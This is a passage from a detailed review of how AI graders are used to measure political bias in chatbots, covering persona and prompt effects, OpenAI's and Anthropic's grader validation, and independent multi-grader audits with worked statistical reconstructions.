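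Under the working model, left and right personas differed mainly in strictness in Llama 3.1 8B and mainly in lean in Llama 3.1 70B. In the 8B model, left personas flagged 18 percentage points more of the attacks on the left than right personas did, and 13 points more of the attacks on the right. The average of these gaps, about 16 points, is the difference in strictness, and half the difference between them, about 3 points, is lean. In the 70B model, left personas flagged 17 points more of the attacks on the left and 11 points fewer of the attacks on the right, which gives 3 points of strictness and 14 of lean.

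The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the first used material and a model that were both unlikely to reveal a political lean. The second study's comparisons support this. On general hate speech, where the targets were mostly religious, ethnic and similar groups, the largest model's kappa was 0.88 within a political corner and 0.84 between corners. On political posts, it was 0.58 and 0.41. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two kappas grew from 0.01 on general hate speech to 0.09 on political posts. The gap was therefore much wider on political posts at both model sizes, and it was wider for the larger model on both kinds of material. The first study also relied on agreement between personas, which would not have shown whom each persona was protecting.

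The problem would not have shown up in accuracy figures either. On general hate speech, Llama 3.1 70B was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one.

Neither study compared the personas with real partisans who rated the same items, so neither shows that models inherit or amplify partisans' biases. Human annotators had labeled all 688 political posts hateful, so the test can't show which personas would wrongly flag legitimate criticism. The models were all open and dated from 2024 and early 2025. Three of them rated the political posts, and only the two Llama models allow a clean comparison of sizes.

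Few developers would tell a bias grader to act as a partisan, but many give it a role, such as "You are an experienced editor". Except for 40 personas with explicit left-wing or right-wing labels, these studies based each persona's political position on the answers the model gave when adopting it. The researchers chose the most extreme few hundred out of 200,000 personas, so a typical job title should matter much less. A grader's lean is still worth checking with and without its assigned role.

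### Supplied definitions

A developer might hope to override a grader's political lean by giving it a careful definition of bias. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how far models follow a supplied definition, though of toxicity rather than political bias. Nine models labelled texts from five datasets that define toxicity differently. For example, a definition from online gaming may cover any disruptive behaviour, while one for hate speech may require an attack on someone's identity.

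The models responded to the definitions they were given, even unsuitable ones. When the researchers substituted a narrow definition of hate speech, the share of texts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low, and with the broadest definitions it was 9 to 13 points too high. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a developer can't use it to detect a definition that doesn't fit.

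Verdicts on individual texts were harder to correct. Casanova and colleagues first gave the models only the name of the concept, then added the right definition, worked examples or both. These additions corrected 34.8% of the models' initial errors, but only 20.8% of the errors where the model had stated more than 90% confidence. Even these rates may overstate how much the additions helped, because with two possible labels any change to a wrong verdict makes it right, so some corrections are probably luck. Average accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.0% when the models received the right definition.

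In this study, an "error" is a disagreement with a dataset's human labels. Those labels can reflect particular beliefs, as the toxicity detector in *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests, so some of the persistent errors may be defensible judgments.

The researchers also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words, then measured how closely the explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations labelled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary for general readers, Casanova and colleagues recommend making this comparison before large-scale labelling. The same check could work for political bias. A candidate grader that explains bias only in terms of factual errors is probably a poor choice for detecting one-sided emphasis.

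For bias ratings, these results suggest that a rubric can change a grader's overall strictness fairly easily but may leave many of its particular judgments intact. The study did not measure political lean, so it shows neither inheritance nor amplification of a lean, and whether one would survive a change of rubric is an open question. The failure of the instruction to ignore party names in the Austrian experiment is a reason for pessimism. The nine models included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several from the Llama and Mistral families, none newer than January 2025.

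### Skewed examples

Grading prompts often include a few worked examples with verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts affects a grader, using a non-political task. Llama 3.1 8B decided whether answers to questions about short videos matched the reference answers, and each prompt contained four examples of acceptance or rejection. The researchers changed the examples while keeping the answers fixed, and compared the grader with a human consensus on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

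The table shows how many percentage points more often the grader accepted answers than the humans did:

| Examples that showed acceptance | NExT-QA dataset | MSVD-QA dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Two of four (two sets of examples) | −1.0 and −1.5 | −2.0 and +2.5 |
| Three of four | +29.5 | +19.5 |

The grader became far too lenient when most of its examples were acceptances, but it did not become too strict when most were rejections. On NExT-QA, the grader with mostly accepting examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to accept answers, so accepting examples reinforced that tendency, while rejecting examples first had to overcome it.

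The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples had a majority of acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of question types. A separate comparison using one example per prompt supports the direction of the effect, with acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher after an accepting example than after a rejecting one. The researchers did not test a more extreme majority of rejections or any grader other than Llama 3.1 8B, which was already more than two years old when the paper appeared. The word "inherits" in the paper's title refers to the prompt's examples, so the result does not show that a grader inherits a human political lean.

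The examples in a prompt could make two bias graders appear to differ in strictness when they don't. If one developer's prompt mostly shows acceptable answers and another's mostly shows biased ones, the same chatbot might receive different scores. It is hard to predict which score would be higher, because a grader that tends to answer "yes" would be lenient when asked whether an answer is acceptable and harsh when asked whether it is biased.

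The examples in a grader's prompt could also introduce a political lean even when their verdicts are balanced. For instance, a prompt might contain two unbiased answers and two biased ones that both favour the right. Horych and colleagues' method could have a similar problem, because it gave the labelling models the human-labelled sentences most similar to each new one. Choosing examples by similarity does not guarantee a balance of verdicts or political sides, so a lean in the human labels could pass into the models' labels and then into the classifier. Developers can avoid the obvious imbalance by using mirror-image examples with equal scores, and can then check the grader on mirror-image texts that are not in the prompt.

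## How AI developers check their own graders

OpenAI and Anthropic use their own language models to grade chatbots for political bias, and both published their methods in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI tested its grader on answers the company had prepared. Anthropic compared its grader with two other models and published more detail. Neither company reported how often its grader agreed with human raters.

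### OpenAI's scores for single answers

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawing on party platforms and on cultural issues such as gender roles. Each topic has five prompts, which run from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades the responses for five kinds of bias:

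- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for just one.
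- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a valid reason.

The grader lists the problems it finds, scores each of five kinds of bias, and then gives a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI published a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which has no formula for combining the five scores into the final one.

OpenAI validated its grader throughout development by checking its scores against reference answers that illustrate OpenAI's own standard of objectivity. But the same answers had guided the design of the rubric, so the check mainly shows that the grader applies OpenAI's standard. It can't show whether liberals and conservatives would accept that standard. OpenAI doesn't report how closely the grader agrees with human raters, how its scores compare with a second model's, or how much they vary between runs.

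Even the reference answers did not score zero, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric. A grader that is equally strict with both sides would do little harm when comparing models, but one that is stricter with one side would be a problem. OpenAI could check for this with data it already has by comparing the reference answers' scores on liberal and conservative prompts. If the answers are equally good on both sides, any consistent gap must come from the grader.

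That comparison would help interpret one of OpenAI's main findings, that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. The models may be more likely to go along with an angry liberal, but a grader biased against left-favouring answers would produce the same result, and so would liberal prompts that were more provocative. The liberal and conservative prompts differ in more than their political slant. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and the conservative one asks why the military isn't protecting the border from an invasion.

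OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic presumably had nothing to do with politics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, up to about 0.17% of its political responses could have shown signs of bias, which is still low. The estimate also depends on the cut-off score for counting a response as biased, which OpenAI does not give.

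### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as persuasive essays for and against a policy. The model under test answers both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two answers by comparing them.

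Anthropic explains the grading in the technical notes published with the code for its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. The grader can choose (A) the first response is better, (B) the second is better or (C) they are similarly helpful. The criteria depend on the task. For arguments, the grader considers evidence and persuasiveness, while for stories it considers originality, execution and how engaging they are.

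A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Anthropic uses the probability that the grader assigns to "C", rather than just the grader's choice. A pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs that count. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

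The score therefore measures how often a model treats the two sides unevenly, but not how badly. A slightly weaker essay and a flat refusal to help one side can each count as one failed pair. The score also does not show which side got the worse answers. A model that fails 5% of its pairs scores 95% whether the conservative prompt always got the worse answer or the failures were evenly divided. The grader's choices between A and B contain this information, and publishing it by political side would make the results much more useful.

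Anthropic also measures refusals and "opposing perspectives", which is how far a response acknowledges counterarguments. The grader scores the second from 1 (a clear and confident argument) to 5 (a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out). Anthropic counts scores of 4 and 5 as acknowledging the other side, and treats a higher percentage of such responses as better. A model could therefore improve its result by hedging until its answers were nearly useless.

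### Working back from 92% agreement

To check the grader, Anthropic took a set of 250 prompts, collected each tested model's responses and had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade them with the same rubric. The percentages below are for even-handedness. The correlations compare the overall scores that two graders gave to the tested models:

| Raters compared | Agreement | Kappa | Correlation, even-handedness | Correlation, opposing perspectives | Correlation, refusals |
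|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | above 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Humans, in a similar test | 85% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The gap between 92% and 0.55 arises because most pairs pass, which makes chance agreement high. Anthropic acknowledges this imbalance but doesn't publish the full table of verdicts. The two figures are enough to reconstruct it roughly, assuming that the kappa also refers to even-handedness. Rearranging the kappa formula gives:

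**chance agreement = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.82**

If both graders called the same share of pairs even-handed, p, then chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.82 gives a p of about 0.90. The published scores support the estimate, since the six models' average is 89.5%. For every 100 pairs, the verdicts would then be about:

| | GPT-5: even-handed | GPT-5: uneven |
|---|---|---|
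| **Sonnet 4.5: even-handed** | 86 | 4 |
| **Sonnet 4.5: uneven** | 4 | 6 |

On these numbers, GPT-5 also flagged only six of the ten pairs that Sonnet 4.5 flagged. That is much less reassuring than 92%, because the test is meant to find uneven answers.

The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 gives a chance agreement of 0.75, which implies that about 85% of pairs passed. Sonnet 4.5 is in both comparisons, and it can't have passed both 90% and 85% of pairs if the responses were the same. Probably Opus 4.1 was stricter than Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 was more lenient, or both. The reconstructed table is therefore only approximate.

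Llama 4 also produced a disproportionate share of the uneven pairs, accounting for 34 of every 63 failures across the six models by the published scores. The other five models had few failures, so the overall agreement figures provide little evidence about how well the graders would agree on which of a good model's answers are uneven.

Llama 4 has an even larger influence on the correlations. Suppose one grader gave the six published scores, and another gave Llama 4 the same 66% but reversed the order of the other five, so that GPT-5 came first and Gemini last. Their correlation would still be 0.90, higher than the 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With only six models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.16 to 0.98. These correlations only weakly support Anthropic's conclusion that the results were "not strongly dependent" on the choice of grader.

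### Why models can agree more than people and still be wrong

Anthropic notes that the models were much more consistent than human raters, who agreed 85% of the time in a similar test. Consistency is useful in a grader, but it doesn't make the verdicts right. If two graders disagree on 8% of pairs and each pair has a correct verdict, at least one grader is wrong about each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 4%. The true error rate could be much higher, because both graders could be wrong about the pairs they agree on.

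Human disagreement may also reflect something the models miss. Suppose a liberal and a conservative agree on 85 of 100 pairs. In the other 15, the liberal thinks both sides received equally good answers, and the conservative thinks the conservative side received a worse one. Two AI graders that always judge as the liberal does would agree with each other on all 100 pairs. If the conservative is right about half of the disputed pairs, both graders have missed seven or eight uneven ones.

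Anthropic doesn't report its human raters' politics, so whether they differed in this way is unknown. It also doesn't report how many raters there were, how it recruited them or whether they graded the same pairs as the models. Their 85% agreement is hard to interpret without the share of pairs they called even-handed. Their kappa would be about 0.17 if that share was 90%, as in the reconstruction above, but 0.70 if it was 50%, which is higher than the 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

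In its notes, Anthropic recommends comparing the models' agreement with human agreement, rather than interpreting either figure alone. That is sensible when people and models grade the same items, but it is more important to compare the grader with people from each political side. A grader that agreed with liberals 90% of the time and with conservatives 75% would have a problem that none of Anthropic's published checks could detect.

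### The dispute over Llama 4

The two companies' models disagreed most about Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes what the company found when it examined the disputed pairs by hand. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example by saying only that the issue was complex and that people held different views. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude rated these pairs uneven.

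Claude's reading seems closer to the rubric, which requires graders to consider evidence and persuasiveness. A user who asks for an essay and gets a remark about the issue's complexity has not received equal help. Still, the two models applied different standards under the same instructions, so publishing a rubric is not enough to make scores from different graders comparable.

Thresholds were another source of difference between the graders. GPT-5's token probabilities weren't available, so Anthropic had it answer with a letter or number and looked for the thresholds on Claude's probabilities that best matched those answers. A threshold of 0.5 worked well enough for even-handedness and refusals. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered it to 0.1, so a response counted as presenting them if Claude gave at least a 10% probability to a score of 4 or 5.

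This adjustment can correct for Claude evidently being stricter than GPT-5 in scoring hedging, but not for a difference in political lean, because the same threshold applies to answers for both sides. It also makes agreement on opposing perspectives look somewhat higher than it would be on new data, unless Anthropic used separate sets of responses to choose the threshold and measure agreement. This problem doesn't affect the 92% figure for even-handedness.

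### Models that grade themselves

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall has objected to having models grade themselves. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. In OpenAI's, GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers and those of three other OpenAI models. A model might favour its own writing style, and the habits that led it to leave out an argument could also lead it to overlook the omission when grading.

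Anthropic responds to the concern about favouritism with its cross-grader check, in which GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced broadly similar results. The scores are also evidence against crude favouritism, since Sonnet 4.5 rated Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. The paired design gives some protection too, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. A grader that favours its own style should favour both about equally, so the preference largely cancels out.

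A second AI grader is a better check for favouritism than for a lean that most models share. Suppose Claude writes an essay against rent control and leaves out the argument that opponents consider their best. A Claude grader may not detect the omission, and GPT-5 may not either, because Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on much of the same public text. Opponents of rent control would be much more likely to notice it.

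The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's test. Its grader scores one answer at a time, so a preference for its own style could directly lower its own bias score. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models, but the grader was also a GPT-5 model. The improvement may well be real, and a second grader from another company would be an inexpensive way to check.

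### What the companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, two weeks before the US midterm elections, still points to the 2025 evaluation as the company's test of political bias. It describes OpenAI as a leader in such evaluations but gives no new scores or further checks of the grader.

Anthropic has published new scores more often. *An update on our election safeguards*, released in April 2026, reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also said that three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, were helping Anthropic examine how its models handle free expression and political conversations. An outside review could supply the missing comparison with human raters if it includes raters from both political sides.

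In June, Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Sonnet 5, but identified the grader only as "a Claude grader", without a version. It had also changed how the test handles responses in unusual formats, such as separate documents, which slightly altered the scores of earlier models. Anthropic reran some of those models and left out Claude Fable 5, which it had not retested. That was good practice, and a change of grader calls for the same care, because even an update to the same model can change how strictly it grades.

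Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. On 14 October, Anthropic reported a 99% even-handedness score for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, covered the result in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site checked five Anthropic pages and did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or a margin of error, though Anthropic may have disclosed them elsewhere.

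These details matter more as scores approach 100%. If Anthropic used all 1,350 pairs, a score of 99% means about 14 failures, compared with about 68 at 95%. The models may have become more even-handed, but a more lenient grader could produce the same rise. In 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of pairs, so changing the grader could easily shift a score by more than the remaining percentage point. Anthropic's prompts have also been public since November 2025, so newer models' training data may include them.

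The Stochastic Parrot ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts and graders from outside Anthropic. Qwen3.8-27B passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each of them on 35. This is modest evidence that the high scores don't depend on a Claude grader. But the confidence intervals run from 82% to 100%, so the test can't distinguish a true pass rate of 99% from one of 95%. The graders were also, again, all language models.

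## Independent audits that compare several AI graders

In 2026, several research teams published audits of political bias that used two to four AI graders, usually from different companies. When the grader changed, the direction of a difference generally stayed the same, and so did the ranking of the tested models, though less reliably. The level of the scores changed, as did the zero point, which is the score a neutral text receives.

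### Close agreement around a displaced zero

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight language models through 20 role-played political dilemmas, such as a town voting on a higher minimum wage. Scores run from −100 (completely right-wing) to +100 (completely left-wing). The graders were Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen because in early tests Grok's own answers were furthest right, GPT's were furthest left and Claude's were relatively central. The three still agreed closely, with weighted kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

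The graders also scored three control answers. A clearly left-leaning answer averaged +50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one +15.5. All the graders placed the balanced answer on the left-leaning side of zero, and their scores for it had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

Kappa can't detect a shared error like this one, and the scoring formula probably explains much of it. The graders rate each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, and the formula counts five as left-wing and five as right-wing. It treats "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, so weighing both sides moves an answer's score to the left whatever its politics. Suppose such an answer gets 18 for pragmatism, 3 for certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else. It is 8 points above the midpoint on pragmatism and 7 below it on certainty, so its weighted score is 8 ×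 0.875 + 7 × 1.0, or 14 points to the left. Graders who follow this rubric faithfully will agree closely, but they will all score such answers too far to the left.

Khetan and Khetan attribute the displacement to how AI graders interpret neutrality, but the rubric is at least as likely a cause. They also used only one answer meant to be balanced, and no human raters confirmed that it was.

The balanced answer scored about 16 points to the left of zero, which affects the study's main finding. Seven of the eight models averaged 25 to 39 points to the left of zero, but only 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced answer. Grok averaged −7.8, where negative scores are on the right. That was not significantly different from zero, but it was 23 points to the right of the balanced answer. (The paper also gives Grok averages of −17.8 and −22.7.) It would be safer to report each model's distance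 from a set of balanced control answers than from zero.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows the baseline of their own scoring scale. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of prompts about the same invented violation of international law, with the two countries' roles swapped. For example, in one version Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill Ukrainian civilians, and in the other Ukrainian forces kill Russian civilians. A grader then compared the two answers and scored how unevenly they treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

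For the baseline, the researchers reworded only the prompt's opening line and kept the countries' roles the same. On scenarios about countries in conflict or political tension, the main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the resulting pairs of answers an average score of 2.54, and the second grader, GLM-4.7, gave them 3.94. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points with Claude and 1.62 with GLM. Most of a typical score therefore reflects ordinary variation between two long answers, and a model that treated every country alike would still not score 0 with either grader.

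### Similar direction, different strictness

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate its articles on 1,394 members of government from 145 countries, along with the Wikipedia articles on the same people. The five-point scale runs from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". The table shows how often each grader chose the neutral midpoint:

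| Grader | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

All four graders, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than the encyclopedia Grok wrote. But they differed widely on how many articles were biased. Claude's ratings alone would class about two thirds of the Wikipedia articles as biased, and DeepSeek's about a tenth. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.40. The four gave identical ratings to only 24% of articles, though their ratings were within one point of each other 88% of the time.

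The size of the gap between the encyclopedias also depends on the grader. The average difference is 9.2 percentage points, but more than half of it comes from Claude, and without Claude it is 5.8. Vlahos and colleagues warn that an audit using only Grok and DeepSeek would probably underestimate the gap. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio is higher for DeepSeek than for Claude. DeepSeek flagged about 1.5 times as many Grokipedia articles as Wikipedia articles, compared with 1.3 times for Claude.

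Grok's verdict is good evidence that the result doesn't come from graders favouring their own writing. But Vlahos and colleagues' broader conclusion, that the patterns they found are "not an artifact of rater bias", is too strong. All four models probably trained on Wikipedia and may have learned to treat its tone as neutral. The grading prompt also defined neutrality in terms based on Wikipedia's own policy. When the researchers removed the definition for a sample of 100 article pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, but removing it can't undo what the models learned in training.

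Abboud and colleagues' two graders also differed in strictness but ranked the seven tested models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93). For every model, GLM's average scores for countries in conflict or tension were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's. Because of this difference, the intraclass correlation was lower for absolute agreement (0.74) than for consistency (0.89). Abboud and colleagues call GLM "more lenient", but higher scores on this scale mean more uneven treatment, so GLM was the stricter grader.

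Results that depend on a cut-off are especially sensitive to the choice of grader. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines "ideological mimicry", a model's tendency to shift its stance towards the politics that a user's wording suggests. For instance, one version of a question might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". Ten models answered in free text, and three graders placed each answer on a five-point scale.

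The choice of grader hardly affected the average shifts. The researchers tested two kinds of wording on each of the ten models, and all 20 effects were positive and significant when each grader was used alone. Using one grader instead of the median of three changed the estimated shift by 0.09 points on average.

The researchers also counted how often changing the terms moved an answer from one side of the issue to the other. For the seven open-weight models, this happened in 7.8% of pairs with Command A as the grader, 8.4% with Gemma 3 and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout. A one-point disagreement between graders about a single answer barely affects an average, but it can change this count. For example, if one grader scores a pair of answers 2 and 4 and another scores it 3 and 4, only the first counts as a reversal, because 3 is neutral.

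### When a grader's bias cancels

Researchers often accept a biased grader because they only want to compare conditions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument explicitly. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on short news items, then added a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, or both. Three graders scored each response from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers measured how far the score moved from that of the response without those additions. They assume that any systematic bias in the graders is "approximately stable across conditions", so that subtracting the scores removes it.

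The working model shows what subtraction does when one grader scores a chatbot before and after a change:

**difference in score = change in severity + lean × (side after − side before) + noise**

When a chatbot's scores before and after an update are compared, the grader's strictness again cancels, but its lean cancels only if the answers favour the same side both times. For example, a grader might have a strictness of +0.10 and a lean of −0.05, where the lean makes it harsher on left-favouring answers. If a chatbot's answers favour the left with a severity of 0.30, the grader gives them 0.45. If an update reduces their severity to 0.20, the score falls to 0.35, which correctly reflects the improvement of 0.10. If the update instead makes the answers favour the right with a severity of 0.30, the score also falls to 0.35, although the chatbot is as biased as before.

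Abboud and colleagues' main comparison measures how much more unevenly each model treats countries in conflict or tension than it treats fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany. Subtracting one score from the other works well here. GLM's raw scores were far higher than Claude's, but the two graders' estimates of the difference were within 0.30 points of each other for every model.

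The researchers made 21 comparisons of this kind, some of which tested the effect of changing the scenario's date or telling the model to accept the stated facts. The two graders' scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of them, with a detectable effect in 11 and none in eight. In the other two, the estimates were similar but only one grader's was statistically significant.

In their audit of Grokipedia and Wikipedia, Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician to expert ratings of their party, then estimated how the articles' scores changed as parties became more right-wing on economics. For each standard deviation to the right, Grokipedia's portrayals became 0.221 points more favourable, while Wikipedia's hardly changed (−0.005). The graders' politics should have little effect on the difference of 0.226, because the same graders rated both articles about each politician. If they regard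 even a neutral article about a right-wing politician as too favourable, they should do so for both encyclopedias, and subtracting one result from the other should cancel the error.

The graders' own lean could, however, distort the separate figures for each encyclopedia. If the graders lean left and this alone adds 0.22 points for each standard deviation, Grokipedia is even-handed and Wikipedia penalises right-wing politicians by about 0.23 points. If their lean adds only 0.11 points, the two encyclopedias are about equally biased in opposite directions. Both possibilities fit the ratings as well as the study's own conclusion that Grokipedia favours the economic right and Wikipedia is neutral on that dimension.

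### When the bias depends on the content

Subtraction also fails if a grader's bias changes with the content it reads. Abboud and colleagues tested for this by replacing the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. Masking the names barely changed how uneven the answers seemed. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional ones.

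Masking affected which country seemed favoured more than it affected the total scores. When Claude identified a favoured side in pairs involving Israel, that side was Israel 78% of the time with the names visible and 50% with them hidden. The share for the United States fell from 79% to 54%, but Ukraine's fell only from 82% to 72%. Hiding the names may have removed the influence of Claude's own preferences, or it may have removed knowledge Claude needed to interpret the answers, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The total scores ignore direction, so they stayed almost the same even though some apparent leans disappeared.

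The clearest failure comes from a study of disputed history. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested five models on 500 contested events, such as the Soviet cover-up of the 1957 Kyshtym nuclear disaster. The models wrote museum labels, news articles and other texts, first from neutral prompts and then from prompts that explicitly requested a revisionist version. The graders had a factual and a revisionist account of each event for reference. Even with this partial answer key, two of the three graders disagreed about which models resisted revisionism best. The table shows the percentage of responses that each of these graders did not consider closer to the factual account:

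| Tested model | Neutral prompts, GPT-5-nano | Neutral prompts, Gemma 3 | Revisionist prompts, GPT-5-nano | Revisionist prompts, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 39 | 97 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 27 | 33 | 96 | 83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 21 | 26 | 95 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17 | 28 | 72 | 90 |
| Grok 3 mini | 16 | 18 | 77 | 92 |

On neutral prompts, Gemma was stricter than GPT-5-nano with every model, but the two graders ranked the models similarly. On revisionist prompts, Gemma was stricter with Grok and GPT-4.1 mini but more lenient with the other three. GPT-5-nano therefore ranked Grok and GPT-4.1 mini as the most resistant to revisionist requests, while Gemma ranked them as the least resistant. The third grader, Qwen3 235B, produced the same rankings as GPT-5-nano.

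By every grader's count, all five models produced far more revisionist content on request. But the order of the models depends on the grader, even after subtracting the neutral rates. GPT-5-nano's figures show a larger increase for Qwen3 32B (74 points) than for Grok (61), while Gemma's show a larger increase for Grok (74) than for Qwen3 (55).

Fu and colleagues' graders also agreed less about changes in scores than about their levels. When the prompt said nothing about the user, the rank correlation between any two graders was at least 0.91. For the shift caused by adding both the user's identity and opinion, it was between 0.38 and 0.76. Some of this drop is normal, because subtracting one score from another combines the noise in both. A constant bias can't explain the rest, since it doesn't affect a rank correlation. The lower agreement fits poorly with the idea that shifts are safer to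 interpret than levels, though it doesn't prove that the graders' biases changed between conditions.

If a grader's lean varies with content, it could also distort the measured size of the shifts. The two models most responsive to a user's identity moved by up to 9.0 points towards right-leaning users and 7.0 towards left-leaning ones. They may really accommodate right-leaning users more, or they may have started left of centre and had further to move. The graders may also exaggerate the distance on the right, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' scale could be asymmetric.

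### Checks against human raters

Three of the five audits that scored political slant or uneven treatment also checked their graders against people:

| Audit | AI graders | Scale | Agreement between graders | Human raters | Human raters' politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khetan and Khetan | Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −100 to +100 | Weighted kappa 0.84 to 0.91 | None | Not applicable |
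| Vlahos and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five points, against to in favour | Alpha 0.40 | None | Not applicable |
| Abboud and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 | 0 to 15 | ICC 0.89 (consistency), 0.74 (absolute agreement) | Two, on 50 pairs of answers | Not reported |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Command A, Llama 4 Scout | Five points, against to in favour of a position | Correlation 0.70 to 0.79 for open-weight models' answers, 0.44 to 0.62 for closed models' | Three, on 200 answers | Not reported |
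| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | −10 to +10 | Rank correlation at least 0.91 for baseline scores, 0.38 to 0.76 for combined shifts | Three, on 100 answers | Not reported |

Abboud and colleagues designed their check of the AI graders particularly well. Two master's students scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the AI scores. Half of the pairs were a random sample, and the other half were those on which Claude and GLM disagreed most. On the random half, weighted kappa was 0.81 between the students and 0.69 between Claude and the students. On the high-disagreement half, it was 0.67 between the students but only 0.24 between Claude and the students.

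The two students still read the hard cases in much the same way, so the cases were not simply ambiguous. Claude's scores were lower than the students', and GLM's were higher. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 0.69 runs from 0.34 to 0.81.

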